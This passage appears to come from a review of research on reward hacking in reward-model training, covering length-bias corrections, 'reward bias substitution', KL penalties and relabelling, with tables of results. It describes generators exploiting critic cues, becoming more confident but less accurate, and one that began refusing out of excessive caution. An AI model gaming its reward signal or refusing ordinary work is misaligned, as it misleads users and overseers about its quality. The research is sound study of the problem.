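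Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they retested two published corrections for length. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and colleagues (2026), compares the reward model's internal representations of long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes the direction that separates them. In the retest, a small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The table shows correlations averaged over the reward models, ignoring sign.

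| Measure | No correction | Subtracted curve | Removed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation with length within a prompt, maths problems | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Maths problems answered correctly (%) | 62.1 | 61.2 | 62.8 |
| Wins against uncorrected choice, AlpacaEval (%) | – | 49.7 | 51.1 |

Subtracting the curve reduced the correlation across all AlpacaEval answers from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five favoured longer ones on the maths problems. The other correction worked better, probably because it was based on answers to the same prompt.

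The effects on quality were small and uneven. Removing the direction improved maths results on average, but the entire gain came from one older reward model. Another reward model chose worse AlpacaEval answers under both corrections. Some of the same people worked on the retest and the more successful correction. The retest also used the subtracted curve at its default strength, without tuning it for each reward model.

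### How removing one cue can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a repair can fail even if it removes the targeted cue completely. Cues are correlated, so optimisation may shift to another cue, an effect they call *reward bias substitution*. For example, a generator that has to write less may leave out its expressions of doubt, and reward models often score confident wording higher.

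Part of their proof uses a simple setting in which the features of the starting generator's answers follow normal distributions and the critic's score is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose the critic gives length a weight of w, and a repair sets that weight to zero. With a KL penalty of strength β, the repair changes the average of any feature f in the trained generator's answers by

change in f = −(w/β) × cov(f, length)

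where cov is the covariance in the starting generator's answers. Anything that tends to accompany long answers becomes less common, and anything that accompanies short ones becomes more common.

The invented figures below show four starting generators with w/β = 0.5. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the covariances are also correlations. Accuracy is the true measure of quality, and confidence is a cue.

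| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | success |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | improvement with a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | overcorrection |

The critic and the repair are the same in all four rows, so a benchmark of fixed answers would give the same result each time, even if it included the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for any test that uses only fixed data. They also prove that measuring quality and the other cues in the generator's own answers, before and after the repair, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This second result is less surprising, because they define the outcomes by those measurements.

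The critic's weight for confidence doesn't appear in the formula. Confidence rises in the third row because the starting generator's shorter answers were more confident, and it would rise even if the critic gave confidence no weight. A change in another cue therefore doesn't prove substitution, because it can happen without the generator exploiting another flaw in the critic.

### A length penalty in practice

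To test the argument, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran the training four times for each value of λ. All runs used a KL penalty.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
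| Average confidence stated in trivia answers (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

With the strongest penalty, answers were shorter and multiple-choice accuracy was unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have concluded that the repair had worked. But the generator answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and was slightly more confident in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation had moved from length to confidence.

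The loss of accuracy is well supported, although the four runs varied a lot and the 95% interval for the loss at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. The explanation is less certain. Without a penalty, training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because it cut them off at 256, so there was little exploitation of length to correct. The strongest penalty made answers shorter than they had been before training, which is closer to adding a bias towards short answers than to removing a bias towards long ones. At λ = 4, where length was close to its starting value, the fall in accuracy was within the margin of error.

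Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test whether the reward model's scores caused the rise in confidence, or whether an increase in refusals explains some of the lost accuracy. They cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which a generator trained with the same kind of length penalty began to refuse out of excessive caution. That evidence consists of examples, with no comparison to a generator trained without the penalty, but it resembles Pham and colleagues' finding that refusals rose when they penalised copying.

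### When a longer answer deserves its score

Removing a cue also removes whatever valid information it carried. Some questions need long answers, and Bu and colleagues found that two corrections for length, balancing the data and ODIN, each more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. ODIN trains one score to follow length and another to ignore it, then discards the first. They proposed keeping the length score and weighting it according to the prompt.

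They trained a generator with each method and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those from an uncorrected reward model, which averaged 261 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues give these results:

| Correction | Judged better (%) | Judged worse (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 25 | 45 | 125 |
| ODIN | 28 | 31 | 206 |
| Length score weighted by prompt | 37 | 28 | 228 |

The method that kept some of the preference for length did best, and its answers were still shorter than those produced without correction. These results come from single runs by the researchers who proposed that method, so the comparison needs repeating. A critic made to ignore copying or negation would also lose valid information.

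Preference data often can't show how much of a cue is valid. If the longer answers in a dataset are also the more detailed ones, a reward for length and a reward for detail explain people's choices equally well. More data of the same kind won't separate them. Lamparth and colleagues point out that separating them requires something else, such as edits that change only one feature, trusted labels, or an assumption that the valid relationship stays the same across datasets.

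Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none had been tested thoroughly enough to rule out the generator switching to another shortcut. Five lowered quality in at least one test on a generator's outputs, counting the team's own retests. Twelve others improved quality, but their evaluations did not track a full set of other cues. Evaluations of the remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on a generator. When the surveyed experiments trained generators on critics repaired for length, the answers usually became shorter. This supports the claim that the critic's preference causes the exploit, but it does not mean the shorter answers are better.

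### Restraining the generator or relabelling its outputs

Instead of repairing the critic, a developer can strengthen the KL penalty, which restrains every exploit, including those nobody has identified. By the amplification formula, a cue that adds 0.2 to the score multiplies its odds by 7.4 when β is 0.1 and by 2.7 when β is 0.2. But doubling β weakens the reward for real improvements in the same way. Removing the critic's reliance on the cue would reduce the cue's factor to 1 and leave the reward for quality unchanged, provided the repair affected nothing else.

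Repairs can also restrain the generator by accident. Multiplying every score by a constant c has the same effect on the best generator as dividing the KL coefficient β by c. If a repair halves the spread of the scores, the generator behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled, and any exploit will shrink whether or not the critic still gives it higher scores. A benchmark that checks only which answer scores higher can't detect the change in spread. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a repair. A developer could then rescale the repaired scores before comparing generators.

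A third option is to relabel. The developer trains the generator for a short time, has people label a sample of its new outputs, adds them to the critic's training data, retrains the critic, and repeats. The training data then contains examples of whatever the generator currently overuses, including cues nobody suspected. In the Sudoku experiment with mislabelled grids, correct labels for even a few hundred of the generator's invalid grids ending in 7 would have contradicted the cue.

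Relabelling deals directly with the gap between fixed test data and the generator's own text, but the generator changes after each round, so the labels always apply to an earlier version of it. Relabelling also depends on people noticing what is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to detect factual errors in assertive text. If a repair has made a generator more assertive and less accurate, new human labels could reinforce the change.
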